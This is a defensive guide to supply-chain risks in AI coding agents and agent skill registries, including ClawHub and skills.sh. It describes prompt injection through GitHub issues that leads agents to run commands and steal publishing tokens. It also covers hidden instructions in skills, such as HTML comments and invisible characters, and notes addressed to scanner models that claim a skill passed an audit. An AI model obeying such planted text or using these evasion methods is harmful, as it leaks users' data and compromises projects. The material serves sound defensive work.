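Some projects use a coding agent to sort or answer GitHub issues, which are public bug reports or requests that anyone can file on most open projects. The agent often runs inside the project's build service, where it may have access to an API key for the model and a token that can modify the repository.

This lets anyone with a GitHub account attempt prompt injection by opening an issue. If the injection succeeds and the agent has a shell tool, the attacker can run commands on a machine that holds the project's secrets. The attacker can then, in effect, change the code without opening a pull request for a maintainer to review or reject.

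In August 2026, the security research company Novee Security demonstrated attacks that used malicious issues against Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. According to the security news site SC Media, these issues could lead to agents running code, stealing credentials and modifying repositories. Another flaw in Claude Code let an attacker get data out by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Limiting an agent to a list of permitted websites therefore doesn't stop leaks if strangers can receive data through one of those sites.

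Attackers had already used the general method in February 2026. They sent a malicious issue title to the triage workflow of the coding agent Cline, which let them steal an npm publishing token and release an unauthorized version of Cline.

Better models may follow such instructions less often, but a project can limit the damage without relying on that. An agent that sorts issues needs permission to read and label them, but it can run in a job with no publishing credentials, no right to change code and no general internet access. To propose a fix, it can open a pull request for a person to review, like any other contributor. AI agents can also submit or publish harmful code because of an error, someone's instructions or a prompt injection.

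### Requiring a second reviewer

GitHub can refuse to merge a change into a protected branch, such as the main line of code, until someone other than its author has approved it. This stops a careless maintainer from merging unreviewed code and forces an attacker with one stolen account to deceive or compromise a second person. The rule should also cover administrators and changes to the build workflow's files. Otherwise, one administrator can bypass review, or one maintainer can change how the project publishes packages.

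A second review helps only if the reviewer can recognize the problem. In the adapters, the username check looked like a convenience and had a passing test, so a second reviewer might well have approved it. Giving reviewers a written question, such as "can the sender change this field?", would help more than another general review.

The rule also covers only changes that go through the protected branch. It would not have applied to the Mastra releases, because the attacker changed the packages and not the repository.

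### Building outside contributions without secrets

A build service has to run a stranger's code to test a pull request. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from ordinary tests of pull requests from forks. A maintainer can undo this protection by adding a workflow that runs with the project's own permissions, for instance whenever somebody comments on a pull request.

The npm package openapi-react-query-codegen had such a workflow, which published trial versions of proposed changes. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* identifies three flaws in it. The workflow did not check who had commented, so any GitHub user could start it. It also fetched the code from the proposed change, and it had permission to request npm publishing credentials. Installing the project's dependencies then ran a script from the fetched code, and that script could request the credentials.

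It is safer to test the contribution in a job with no secrets, and to publish only from a separate job that runs after a maintainer has merged the change. Penligent recommends a clean release environment that does not install arbitrary dependencies. The two jobs should not share a cache, because a stranger's code could leave altered files there for the release job to use. Even with this separation, a harmful change will reach the release job if a maintainer merges it.

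### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing replaces long-lived tokens, which an attacker could steal from a laptop or the build service, with credentials that expire quickly. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity. npm compares the statement with the maintainer's settings and accepts the release if they match.

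Mastra used this method for its ordinary releases and still lost control of its packages, because npm also accepted the maintainer's token. A project gets the full benefit only when it switches off the other ways to publish.

Trusted publishing also does not check the code that the workflow releases. In June 2026, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a worm, a program that spreads by infecting further packages. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm checked the workflow's filename but not the branch it ran on, so the attackers could publish from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch. The packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the source and build process that produced them. These attestations correctly named the throwaway branch, but nobody checked it. *Attackers Abuse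 npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance that September. Maintainers can reduce this risk by allowing publishing only from a release environment that is restricted to a protected branch.

A flaw in npm's trusted publishing that became public in October 2026 came from the same mistake as in OpenClaw's adapters. Trusted publishing relied on a GitHub repository's name instead of its permanent ID. If a project abandoned a name that a package's settings still trusted, someone else could claim the name and publish the package without stealing any credentials (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

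The security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over this way, though that doesn't mean anyone did. Together they had over 10 million downloads, but that figure is a running total, so most of the packages probably had few users compared with Mastra. Still, Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent as it tried to install one of them.

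GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report. A trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless npm has validated it (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). To validate it, the maintainer has to complete a successful release within that time (Smith, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, 2026). This removes configurations that somebody set up and forgot, which could otherwise have stayed valid long after the repository's name changed hands. Maintainers who rename or delete a repository should still check the publishing settings of every package that refers to it.

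### Staged publishing with human approval

Trusted publishing lets a workflow release a package without anyone present. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes an optional approval step that npm added in 2026. The workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it on npm's website or from the command line, using two-factor authentication. GitHub recommends combining this step with trusted publishing. A project can also restrict its trusted workflow to staging, so that npm rejects any attempt by that workflow to publish directly.

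This would help against someone who controls the workflow but not a maintainer's second factor. The Red Hat attackers, for instance, would have had to persuade a maintainer to approve each package. The restriction covers only the trusted workflow, so an attacker with a token that can still publish directly could bypass the queue. A project in Mastra's position would also have to block such tokens.

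Approval is better evidence that a maintainer intended a release than that its contents are safe. A maintainer will probably notice an unexpected package in the queue, especially if a hundred arrive at once, but a harmful change inside an expected release is much easier to miss. In Mastra's case, the only clue would have been one new dependency, and a maintainer who looked up the listed version would have found clean code. Maintainers should at least compare the queued package with the previous release and ask for an explanation of every new dependency.

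### No publishing from personal machines

A developer's laptop runs many programs, which may include the agents and extensions that this kind of attack targets. Malware on the laptop could steal a publishing token or alter a package just before the upload. A build service that starts each release on a fresh machine reduces that risk and records how it built the package.

OpenClaw forbids its maintainers from publishing plugins from a local shell. They have to use the shared workflow and inspect a preview run before the real release. If npm rejects the workflow's credentials, they must repair the trusted-publishing settings and may not use their own credentials instead. This last rule applies when a maintainer is most tempted to publish by hand, after a failed release. However, it also means that a fault in the build service can delay an urgent security fix.

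A written rule cannot stop an attacker who already has a maintainer's token, so the registry also has to refuse releases that break the rule. Staged publishing still depends on the personal device the maintainer uses to approve the package. The maintainer should not install packages or try out extensions on that device.

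## Judging a public registry of extensions

An attacker who can't break into an existing project can publish a new extension instead. Second reviewers and protected branches don't help against this, because the attacker owns the extension. Users' safety then depends on who can publish to the registry, what the registry checks, and how fast it removes harmful extensions.

### Publishing on ClawHub

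Anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old can publish on ClawHub. Publishers upload a skill or plugin under the name of a personal account or an organization. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub first checks that the publisher may use that name and that the version, description and files have the right form. It then stores the release and starts automated security checks. A new release may stay unavailable for installation until these finish. The security consultancy Trail of Bits notes in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), a critique of skill marketplaces, that ClawHub accepts only certain file types and no compiled programs or archives.

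OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains the public page where results from three tools appear. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky agent behavior. VirusTotal collects the verdicts of dozens of antivirus products. ClawScan, ClawHub's own reviewer, judges whether a skill's contents fit its description. It reads the skill without running it, according to one audit page (ClawHub, 2026).

Each skill's page gives a risk level, which describes how much power the skill has in normal use, and a status, which is advice to the user on what to do. A skill that posts from its owner's accounts may have a Medium risk level and the status Review even if nothing is wrong with it. A status of Pass means only that the tools found no visible issue above low risk.

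### Getting listed on skills.sh

The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, a directory with no submission step. An author puts a skill in a public GitHub repository, and the skill appears in the directory after someone who has agreed to share usage data installs it with Vercel's command-line tool. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry". A skill's files stay in the author's repository, which can contain any type of file.

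The first reported installation of a new skill triggers a review, so the first user installs it unreviewed. The Claude model checks whether a user could tell from the skill's text files what the skill will do, and checks again when the files change. Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, also audit the listed skills. Vercel hides suspicious skills from its rankings and search results, but anyone with a direct link can still open the page, which shows a warning. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the directory excludes a skill entirely only if it fails every partner's audit.

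A directory that links to other people's repositories is exposed if an attacker takes one over. ClawHub avoids this risk by storing the files itself. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could have taken over. Directories listed 121 skills from these repositories, and one of the skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

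### Badges, stars and download counts

The skills.sh badge, which authors can display in their repositories, shows only how many times people have installed a skill. Within days of launching the site, Vercel saw people inflating their counts. It now uses an AI agent to look for signs of this, such as installations spread evenly around the clock. A person confirms each case before Vercel reduces a count.

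*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub on June 22, 2026, and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. A lack of stars is therefore normal and not a warning sign. Of the skills whose text Xiong and Zhang could read, 85.06% mentioned privileged actions such as running commands or using credentials.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, were associated with a skill still being listed three weeks later. They found no reliable association, and the association with downloads reversed among older skills. Developers sometimes withdraw harmless skills, so staying listed is only an indirect measure of safety. Still, the results don't support a rule such as "install only what has a thousand downloads".

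### How removal works

Any signed-in user can report a ClawHub listing as malicious or misleading. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, staff can then hide the listing, hold the publisher's future releases for review, or ban the account. Publishers can appeal. Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a copy of the staff instructions, adds that staff can permanently revoke a single version. ClawHub then offers a remaining safe version, or hides the skill if there is none. This process doesn't cover honest programming mistakes, which users have to report to the author.

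Registries can be slow to remove malicious extensions. The skill omnicogg installed a program that steals passwords from Macs. The security company JFrog disclosed this in March 2026, but Unit 42 found the skill still available on ClawHub in mid-May. ClawHub deleted it after Unit 42 reported it.

Removing a skill from the registry doesn't clean machines where it is already installed. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that set up scheduled jobs, which kept contacting the attacker after the skills were gone. Hiding a listing on skills.sh leaves its repository on GitHub.

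### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, the security company Koi reported finding 341 malicious skills among 2,857 it had examined on ClawHub. Of the malicious skills, 335 came from a single campaign that Koi called ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov examined the skills with help from an OpenClaw agent named Alex.

More than 100 of the ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 51 as finance or social media tools, according to SC Media. Some had names that closely resembled that of ClawHub's command-line program. The ClawHavoc skills typically listed malware as a "prerequisite", as the yahoofinance skill did. One of the six malicious skills outside the campaign was a weather tool that stole credentials from OpenClaw's configuration file.

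An update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub as of February 16. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share had fallen from 12% to about 8% because ClawHub was growing even faster.

Other counts of the same wave vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reported almost 400 fake trading skills, and the security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analyzed. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious packages, "roughly 20% of listed skills". That is about 11% of Koi's total, so the 20% must be based on a smaller total. ClawHub has since removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious, so these figures don't describe the registry's current state.

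### Other counts and their methods

Snyk audited 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh for flaws ranging from malware to API keys left in the files. A January 2026 study by Liu et al. checked 31,132 skills from two other directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from the same two directories for deliberate harm. They first checked each skill against 14 suspicious patterns, which flagged 4,287. They ran those in containers stocked with fake credentials and recorded what happened. Two researchers then examined the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously. The team confirmed 157 as malicious, and the directories removed all of them.

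Two later studies report the results of the scanners ClawHub uses. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, collected the scanners' verdicts on 67,453 skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (November 2026) compares SkillSpector with another of these scanners, AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent.

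| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Critical flaws, including malware | 13.4% |
| January 2026 study of weaknesses | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills with a weakness | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |
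| Koc and colleagues, June 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | Skills with a malicious verdict | 0.3% |
| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, November 2026 | 84,560 on ClawHub | SkillSpector findings of low severity or above | 91.4% |
| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, November 2026 | 83,473 on ClawHub | AI-Infra-Guard findings of low severity or above | 55.2% |

### Why the shares differ so much

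How risky a registry looks depends largely on whether a study counts skills with a weakness or malicious skills. On skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the share of skills with a weakness was more than 150 times the share confirmed as malicious.

Scanners also flag many more skills than researchers confirm as malicious. The patterns that Liu and colleagues used matched about 27 skills for every one that proved malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects around them, and only 15 (0.52% of the flagged cases) still looked suspicious. This method treats skills that fit into an established project as less suspicious, so it could miss a malicious skill that an attacker had added to one.

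The confirmed counts are probably too low because Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds and never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

Registries use different tools, so their figures are hard to compare. In March 2026, the registries' checks marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The November figures for SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard differ almost as widely, although both tools examined nearly the same skills.

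The date matters because a few attackers publish most of the malicious skills. One was responsible for 54.1% of the cases that Liu and colleagues confirmed. An attacker who uploads hundreds of copies can raise a registry's share of malicious skills within days, and staff can lower it by banning a few accounts. The share also depends on whether researchers count copies separately. *Technical Report* (2026), which lists 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand in an old snapshot of ClawHub, counts a skill again if it reappears under a new name or author.

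Counts of the skills on ClawHub in March 2026 vary by source. Holzbauer and colleagues report 18,412 for March 9, and Xiong and Zhang reconstructed a count of 33,399 for March 20. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts 48,682 in the registry's public Git archive that month, perhaps because the archive kept skills that were no longer listed.

The most useful recent figure for ClawHub is probably from June, when 206 of 67,453 skills, or about 3 in 1,000, had a malicious verdict. Koc and colleagues don't offer this as an estimate of how common malicious skills are, and it excludes any that the scanners missed. It is also an average, so it doesn't give the risk of a particular skill. In February, someone searching for a cryptocurrency wallet was probably in much more danger than the average user.

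### What the registries changed after February 2026

In early February, OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review the large number of submissions in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). ClawHub then added VirusTotal and ClawScan and began blocking downloads of skills flagged as malicious. It announced its partnership with NVIDIA on June 1. skills.sh added audits by Gen, Socket and Snyk, and its command-line tool now shows the results before installing a skill, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*.

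ClawHub also tightened its rules on names. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that outsiders were using official-looking names there. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, reports that 23 of 1,508 listings used such names, that there was no evidence of malicious code, and that all 23 were gone by June 19. Only someone with access to the OpenClaw account can now publish a plugin whose name begins with "@openclaw/".

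Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub's new checks had not blocked between February and May. One, which posed as an assistant for the TradingView charting service, reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite and still had a Pass. Two others made money without stealing passwords, through schemes that ordinary malware detection can miss. money-radar answered financial questions with links that earned its author a commission, and letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from a new token.

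ClawHub has become harder to check from outside in one respect, because its public Git history and the text of its comments became unavailable during Xiong and Zhang's study.

### TrojanPony

On November 26, 2026, the company AIR Security described a campaign it called TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing copies of popular skills for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The attacker presented many of them as improved versions. The copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them.

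ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains how the malware worked. Each copy contained a genuine update program from the text editor Notepad++, renamed but with its original digital signature. When this program starts, it loads a library (a file of shared code) called libcurl.dll from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious library with that name. The signature remained valid because it covered only the update program.

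The copy called ponytail-improved ran the program during installation, while agents-council ran it whenever the agent used the skill's main function. The malicious library then set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to skip several folders when scanning. Finally, it installed MopsStealer, a trojan that survives a restart and downloads further programs to steal credentials.

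AIR counted 487 public GitHub repositories that contained the malware on November 26. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the breakdown:

- 413 were forks of the malicious skills, meaning copies made with GitHub's copying function. The attacker's original account had gone by then, but the forks remained.
- 51 offered a fake PC version of the video game GTA VI.
- 20 were legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into.
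- 3 were fraudulent AI desktop apps.

This figure counts repositories, not infected computers, and some forks may never have had a user. The 20 legitimate repositories all belonged to one developer, Akagi201. The attacker used a stolen token to add the malware to them, along with a workflow that sent the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat.

One of these repositories, learning-cmake, had 3,300 stars, so the malware benefited from the reputation its developer had built. Five other malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, but AIR's researchers suspect that someone, possibly the attacker, inflated that number.

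On November 26, skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills, which had passed three separate audits. Nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal. Trail of Bits had warned in June that the scanners on skills.sh struggled with compiled files. ClawHub's ban on such files would have kept out this version of the attack, although the attacker could have told users to download the program instead, as in ClawHavoc.

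The same malware has spread well beyond skills. *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, December 7, 2026) describes a much larger set of repositories that posed as ordinary software.

### Open submission and curated lists

Vercel defends open submission by comparing skills to the web, where anyone can publish and users decide whom to trust. The volume of new skills supports this approach, since ClawHub gained 31,776 listings in 91 days in the spring of 2026, about 350 a day, far more than a small team could read carefully. A curated list would also leave out much of what people use. The most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills, about 6,500, received 46.93% of all downloads, so approving all of them would still cover less than half of downloads.

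Directories that collect links automatically can also spread malicious repositories. *AgentBaiting*, a July 2026 report by the security company Island, found more than 800 GitHub repositories posing as skills or MCP servers. These repositories appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogs.

Trail of Bits advises against using ClawHub or skills.sh for agents in sensitive settings and recommends that organizations keep their own lists of approved skills. Its staff got test skills past both registries' scanners, and they argue that an attacker can keep altering a skill until it passes. A curator can refuse an unknown publisher even if the skill looks clean. Trail of Bits has an interest in the question because it maintains a curated collection, but TrojanPony passed three audits, which supports its argument.

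Curated lists can fail too. A curator may overlook something, and an attacker who takes over the curator's account can reach everyone who relies on the list. Approval also applies only to the version the curator read. A curated list's limited coverage matters less to a single organization, which may need only a few dozen skills. If an agent can reach credentials or customer data, its owner should allow only a short list of approved skills and use open registries to find candidates for that list.

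### Questions to ask before allowing installs

- **Does the registry store the files or link to them?** If it links, ask what happens when the author renames or abandons the repository.
- **Can someone else take over a name?** *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that lockfiles for skills typically record a name and version but not the contents. A later owner of the name could then supply different files under the same version. The registry should let users install and record an exact content hash.
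- **Which files do the checks cover?** A registry should reject files that its scanners can't read, or at least list them on the audit page.
- **Can people install a release before the checks finish?** If so, an organization can impose its own waiting period.
- **Do the checks cover this customer?** Anthropic opened a marketplace of Claude add-ons to its Team plan in February 2026. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), the malware scan that Anthropic introduced in August covers only Enterprise plans, which have a minimum of 20 seats.
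- **How long does removal take, and who hears about it?** Ask for the dates of the report and the removal in past cases, and whether the registry notified people who had already installed the extension.
- **Does the registry disclose its own security failures?** By default, OpenClaw doesn't publish vulnerabilities in the ClawHub service. It makes an exception when there is evidence of real impact on users or when users need to act.

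## Reviewing an extension before installing it

Registry checks miss some harmful extensions, so someone on the user's side has to review an extension before it runs. This is manageable for skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 31,132 skills, which averaged 287 lines, and the two security researchers who checked a sample by hand spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. A plugin or tool server can be much longer, so the reviewer may have to concentrate on the parts that handle credentials, use the network or start other programs.

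The steps below use an invented skill called free-slots. An OpenClaw owner wants the agent to suggest meeting times and finds the skill on ClawHub. According to its description, it reads the owner's calendar, lists free times and drafts replies to meeting requests. The package contains SKILL.md, a README, a Python script called slots.py and a shell script called setup.sh. The reviewer downloads these files to a folder the agent doesn't use, because OpenClaw loads whatever appears in its skill folders.

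### Confirm the publisher and the original repository

Anyone can copy a popular skill and publish it under a similar name, as the TrojanPony attacker did. The reviewer should start from a source that an imitator doesn't control, such as the project's own website, and follow its link to the registry. A link from the registry listing to the project's repository proves little, since an imitator can add the same link.

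The publisher's other listings also matter. In February, VirusTotal (2026) traced 314 malicious skills to a single publisher, so one malicious listing is reason enough to reject everything else from the same account.

The reviewer then uses a diff tool to compare the registry's files with the same version in the original repository, which takes seconds. With the TrojanPony copies, this would have shown a Windows program that was not in the original. The comparison won't reveal malicious code if an attacker controls both the registry's files and the repository.

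The repository for the free-slots skill is two years old and links to the ClawHub listing. The ClawHub copy is identical except that its SKILL.md has four more lines, which don't appear on the skill's ClawHub page.

### Read the raw files

A web page doesn't always display everything in a file. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that the service classed 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills as malicious. Of those 6,637, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. The sample includes only skills submitted to VirusTotal, so these figures don't give the malicious share of any registry.

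In most of the malicious skills, anyone who opened the files could have seen the harmful instruction or code, though it may have been disguised as routine. In 90 skills (1.4%), the instruction was hidden: 56 had it after a long run of blank lines, 28 had it inside an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, and six involved invisible characters. VirusTotal calls these counts lower bounds because it included a skill only if its analysis had flagged the hidden part.

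A scanner that looks only for theft would miss some of the hidden instructions. One skill looked up World Health Organization statistics. Its last line, far below the visible text, instructed the agent to report zero malaria incidence in Nigeria whatever the data showed.

The reviewer should open each file in a plain text editor, make invisible characters visible, and read to the last line. VirusTotal also recommends removing invisible characters and collapsing blank lines before scanning a file. Otherwise, a scanner may miss a keyword or stop before the end of a long file.

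The four extra lines in the raw SKILL.md of free-slots are an HTML comment. It contains instructions for the agent to check for updates once a day at an address that appears nowhere in the repository, and to include the details of upcoming events "for diagnostics".

### List what the extension runs and contacts

The reviewer should next write a list of every script, compiled program, hook and outside address in the extension. The list should include settings files, because Google Cloud notes that agent instructions, runtime settings and extension packages can all influence what an agent trusts, executes and can reach. It should also include any commands in the instructions that the agent or the user is meant to run, particularly any "prerequisite".

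If the package contains a compiled program, the reviewer should reject the package or build the program from source code that somebody has read. For a tool server, the list should include each tool description exactly as the model receives it.

A reviewer needs to know what the extension sends to each outside address and what it does with the reply. If the agent follows instructions from a web page, that page is effectively part of the extension, and its owner can change it after the review. A security company did this in a June 2026 demonstration, which *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs.

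The list for free-slots is short:

- slots.py connects to the calendar service, reads events and prints the free times.
- setup.sh installs a Python package for handling time zones, in whatever version is newest.
- SKILL.md has the agent run slots.py and, in the hidden comment, contact the update address.

The package contains no compiled programs and no hooks.

### Compare the access with the purpose

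For each item on the list, the reviewer writes down why the extension needs it. Unit 42 recommends checking each network connection against the extension's documentation.

The script slots.py requests permission to read and change all of the owner's calendars. To find free times, it needs only the owner's busy times, and some calendar services offer a permission limited to those. Drafting a reply doesn't require changing a calendar. An update check might need the skill's version number, but not the owner's appointments.

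Legitimate software often has more access than it needs, because broad permissions save the developer trouble. The excess is still a risk, since anyone who later takes over the developer's account will inherit it. Comparing an extension's access with its stated purpose is less useful when the harm is part of the advertised service. A skill that recommends financial products needs a list of products, and its access looks the same whether the recommendations are honest or chosen to earn the publisher a commission.

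### Run it with dummy credentials

The last step is a trial run on a separate machine or in a disposable virtual machine, using accounts the reviewer created for the test. PromptArmor's *Microsoft scan misses 1 million malicious skills* points out that a behavioral test requires running the skill, so a malicious skill will probably have done its harm by then. The trial machine should therefore contain nothing worth stealing.

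The reviewer fills a test calendar with invented appointments, each with an unusual phrase in its title, and records the machine's network traffic. The connection may be encrypted, so the reviewer has to record the requests before encryption. Several runs are better than one, because the model may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

A trial that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that an extension is safe, since malicious code can wait for a certain date or kind of machine before it acts. A trial that reveals suspicious behavior is much more informative. For example, on the second run of free-slots, a request to the update address contains an appointment called "Dentist, 14 Larch Street".

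### The decision on free-slots

The reviewer rejects the skill because it sends private information to an undisclosed address. The comment might be a clumsy attempt at diagnostics or a deliberate way to collect appointments, but the reviewer doesn't have to settle which.

If the owner deletes the comment and keeps the rest, the next update could restore it. The owner mainly wants a list of free times, so writing a short skill with the narrower calendar permission will be enough.

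The reviewer should also report the listing to ClawHub and contact the author through the original repository. The comment appears only in the ClawHub copy, so someone may have taken over the author's publishing account.

### What scanners examine

Few people will do all this for every extension and update, so it makes sense to run a scanner first. Available scanners use four main methods.

**Signature scanning** compares files with known malware. VirusTotal does this with antivirus engines and also checks addresses against reputation services, according to Koc and colleagues. Signature scanning works well for a known password stealer, but not for a new malicious program or a harmful instruction written in English. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a test in which VirusTotal missed most of the thousands of malicious agent tools made with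 a coding model.

**Static code analysis** searches code, without running it, for risky patterns such as a command that downloads and runs a script or a line that reads a credentials file. Legitimate programs do these things too, so a match alone doesn't show that the code is malicious. The method also misses nearly all threats written in prose. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that contains no suspicious code but tells the agent to summarize the user's SSH keys in its reply. In their preliminary comparison, the general-purpose analyzers Semgrep and Bandit detected almost none of the threats in skill instructions.

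**Model-based reading** has a language model read the skill and judge what it does. VirusTotal's Code Insight used Gemini 3 Flash for this in February. The model reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts it refers to, and reports whether the skill runs outside code, reads sensitive data or tries to coerce the agent. A model can understand harmful text, but an attacker can also add text meant to influence the model's judgment. VirusTotal found a supposed security skill called agent-hardening that ended with a note to automated reviewers, claiming that it had passed an audit and should be marked as safe. Yang and colleagues explain that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard treats the files it examines as untrusted for this reason.

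**Formal capability analysis** is meant to prove that a skill stays within its declared access. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, ranks access to each resource as none, read, write or admin, and calculates an upper limit on what the code could do. If that limit is within the declaration, the skill cannot use more access than it declares, provided that the real system behaves as the tool's mathematical model assumes. The proof doesn't cover how the skill uses that access, so a version of free-slots that declared calendar and network access could pass and still send every appointment to a stranger.

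These methods examine different things, so their results rarely agree. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a static analyzer and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one tool, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three tools flagged 0.69% of the full set. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged 14. That comparison somewhat favors VirusTotal, because the model that gives the verdict receives the scanners' results first. SkillSpector checks for risky capabilities more than for malware, and it flagged three quarters of the skills with the milder verdict "suspicious" for that reason.

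### How accurate SkillScan was

SkillScan, the tool Liu and colleagues used to find weaknesses in 26.1% of skills, has the best-documented accuracy test. It first applies static patterns and a set of ready-made text classifiers. If either flags a skill, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the whole skill and gives a verdict.

To test SkillScan, two researchers labeled 200 skills that had not been used to develop it and judged 63 of them vulnerable. SkillScan found 52 of the 63 (82.5% recall). It also flagged eight of the other 137, so 52 of its 60 alarms were correct (86.7% precision). The static patterns alone had higher recall (91.2%) but lower precision (71.4%), so adding the model removed many false alarms but made the tool miss more vulnerable skills.

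The 11 missed skills assembled an outside address only while running, described a harmful action in innocent terms, or had code that became active only under certain conditions. Of the eight false alarms, four were security tools that need sensitive access, two made ordinary network requests, and two had documentation that showed a dangerous pattern as an example.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Liu and colleagues give the precision a margin of error of 4.7 points, which fits a sample of 200. But precision depends only on the 60 alarms, and a sample of 60 has a margin nearly twice as wide. The researchers who labeled the skills initially disagreed on 34 of the 200. Their labels covered only the 14 patterns that SkillScan looks for, so the test couldn't count any other weakness. Newer models would probably review skills better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

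### How well formal analysis did

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.15%. Together, these results imply that it caught about 92.6% of the malicious skills and missed 20.

These figures are better than SkillScan's, but the two tests aren't comparable. Bhardwaj assembled the test set partly from the well-known ClawHavoc attacks, and half of it was malicious. SkillScan was tested on skills taken directly from directories, where the weaknesses were subtler.

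The paper also reports that one of SkillFortify's more sophisticated components, which traces how information flows through a skill, found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The measured accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the more elaborate analysis helps. SkillFortify's distinctive contribution is its guarantee about declared access, which could be valuable if registries required accurate declarations.

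### Five skills that passed ClawHub's checks

Attackers can avoid detection by hosting malicious content on another website, putting it in a file too large to scan, disguising it as routine text, or delaying its effects. They can also include text addressed to the scanner's model. Some schemes involve no malware for a scanner to detect. The five skills that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub used several of these methods.

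| Skill | What it did | Why the checks missed it | What a reader could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Led to a program that steals passwords | The harmful command was on another site | A "prerequisite" that sent the agent to an outside page for instructions |
| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | The same | The same | The same |
| omnicogg | Installed a program that steals passwords | 22 MB of filler made the README too large for many scanners | The file's size, and the command at its start |
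| money-radar | Put the publisher's commission links into financial advice | It contained no malware and fetched the links at each use | An instruction always to use the referral links |
| letssendit | Had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet | It contained no malware | Instructions to send money to a stranger |

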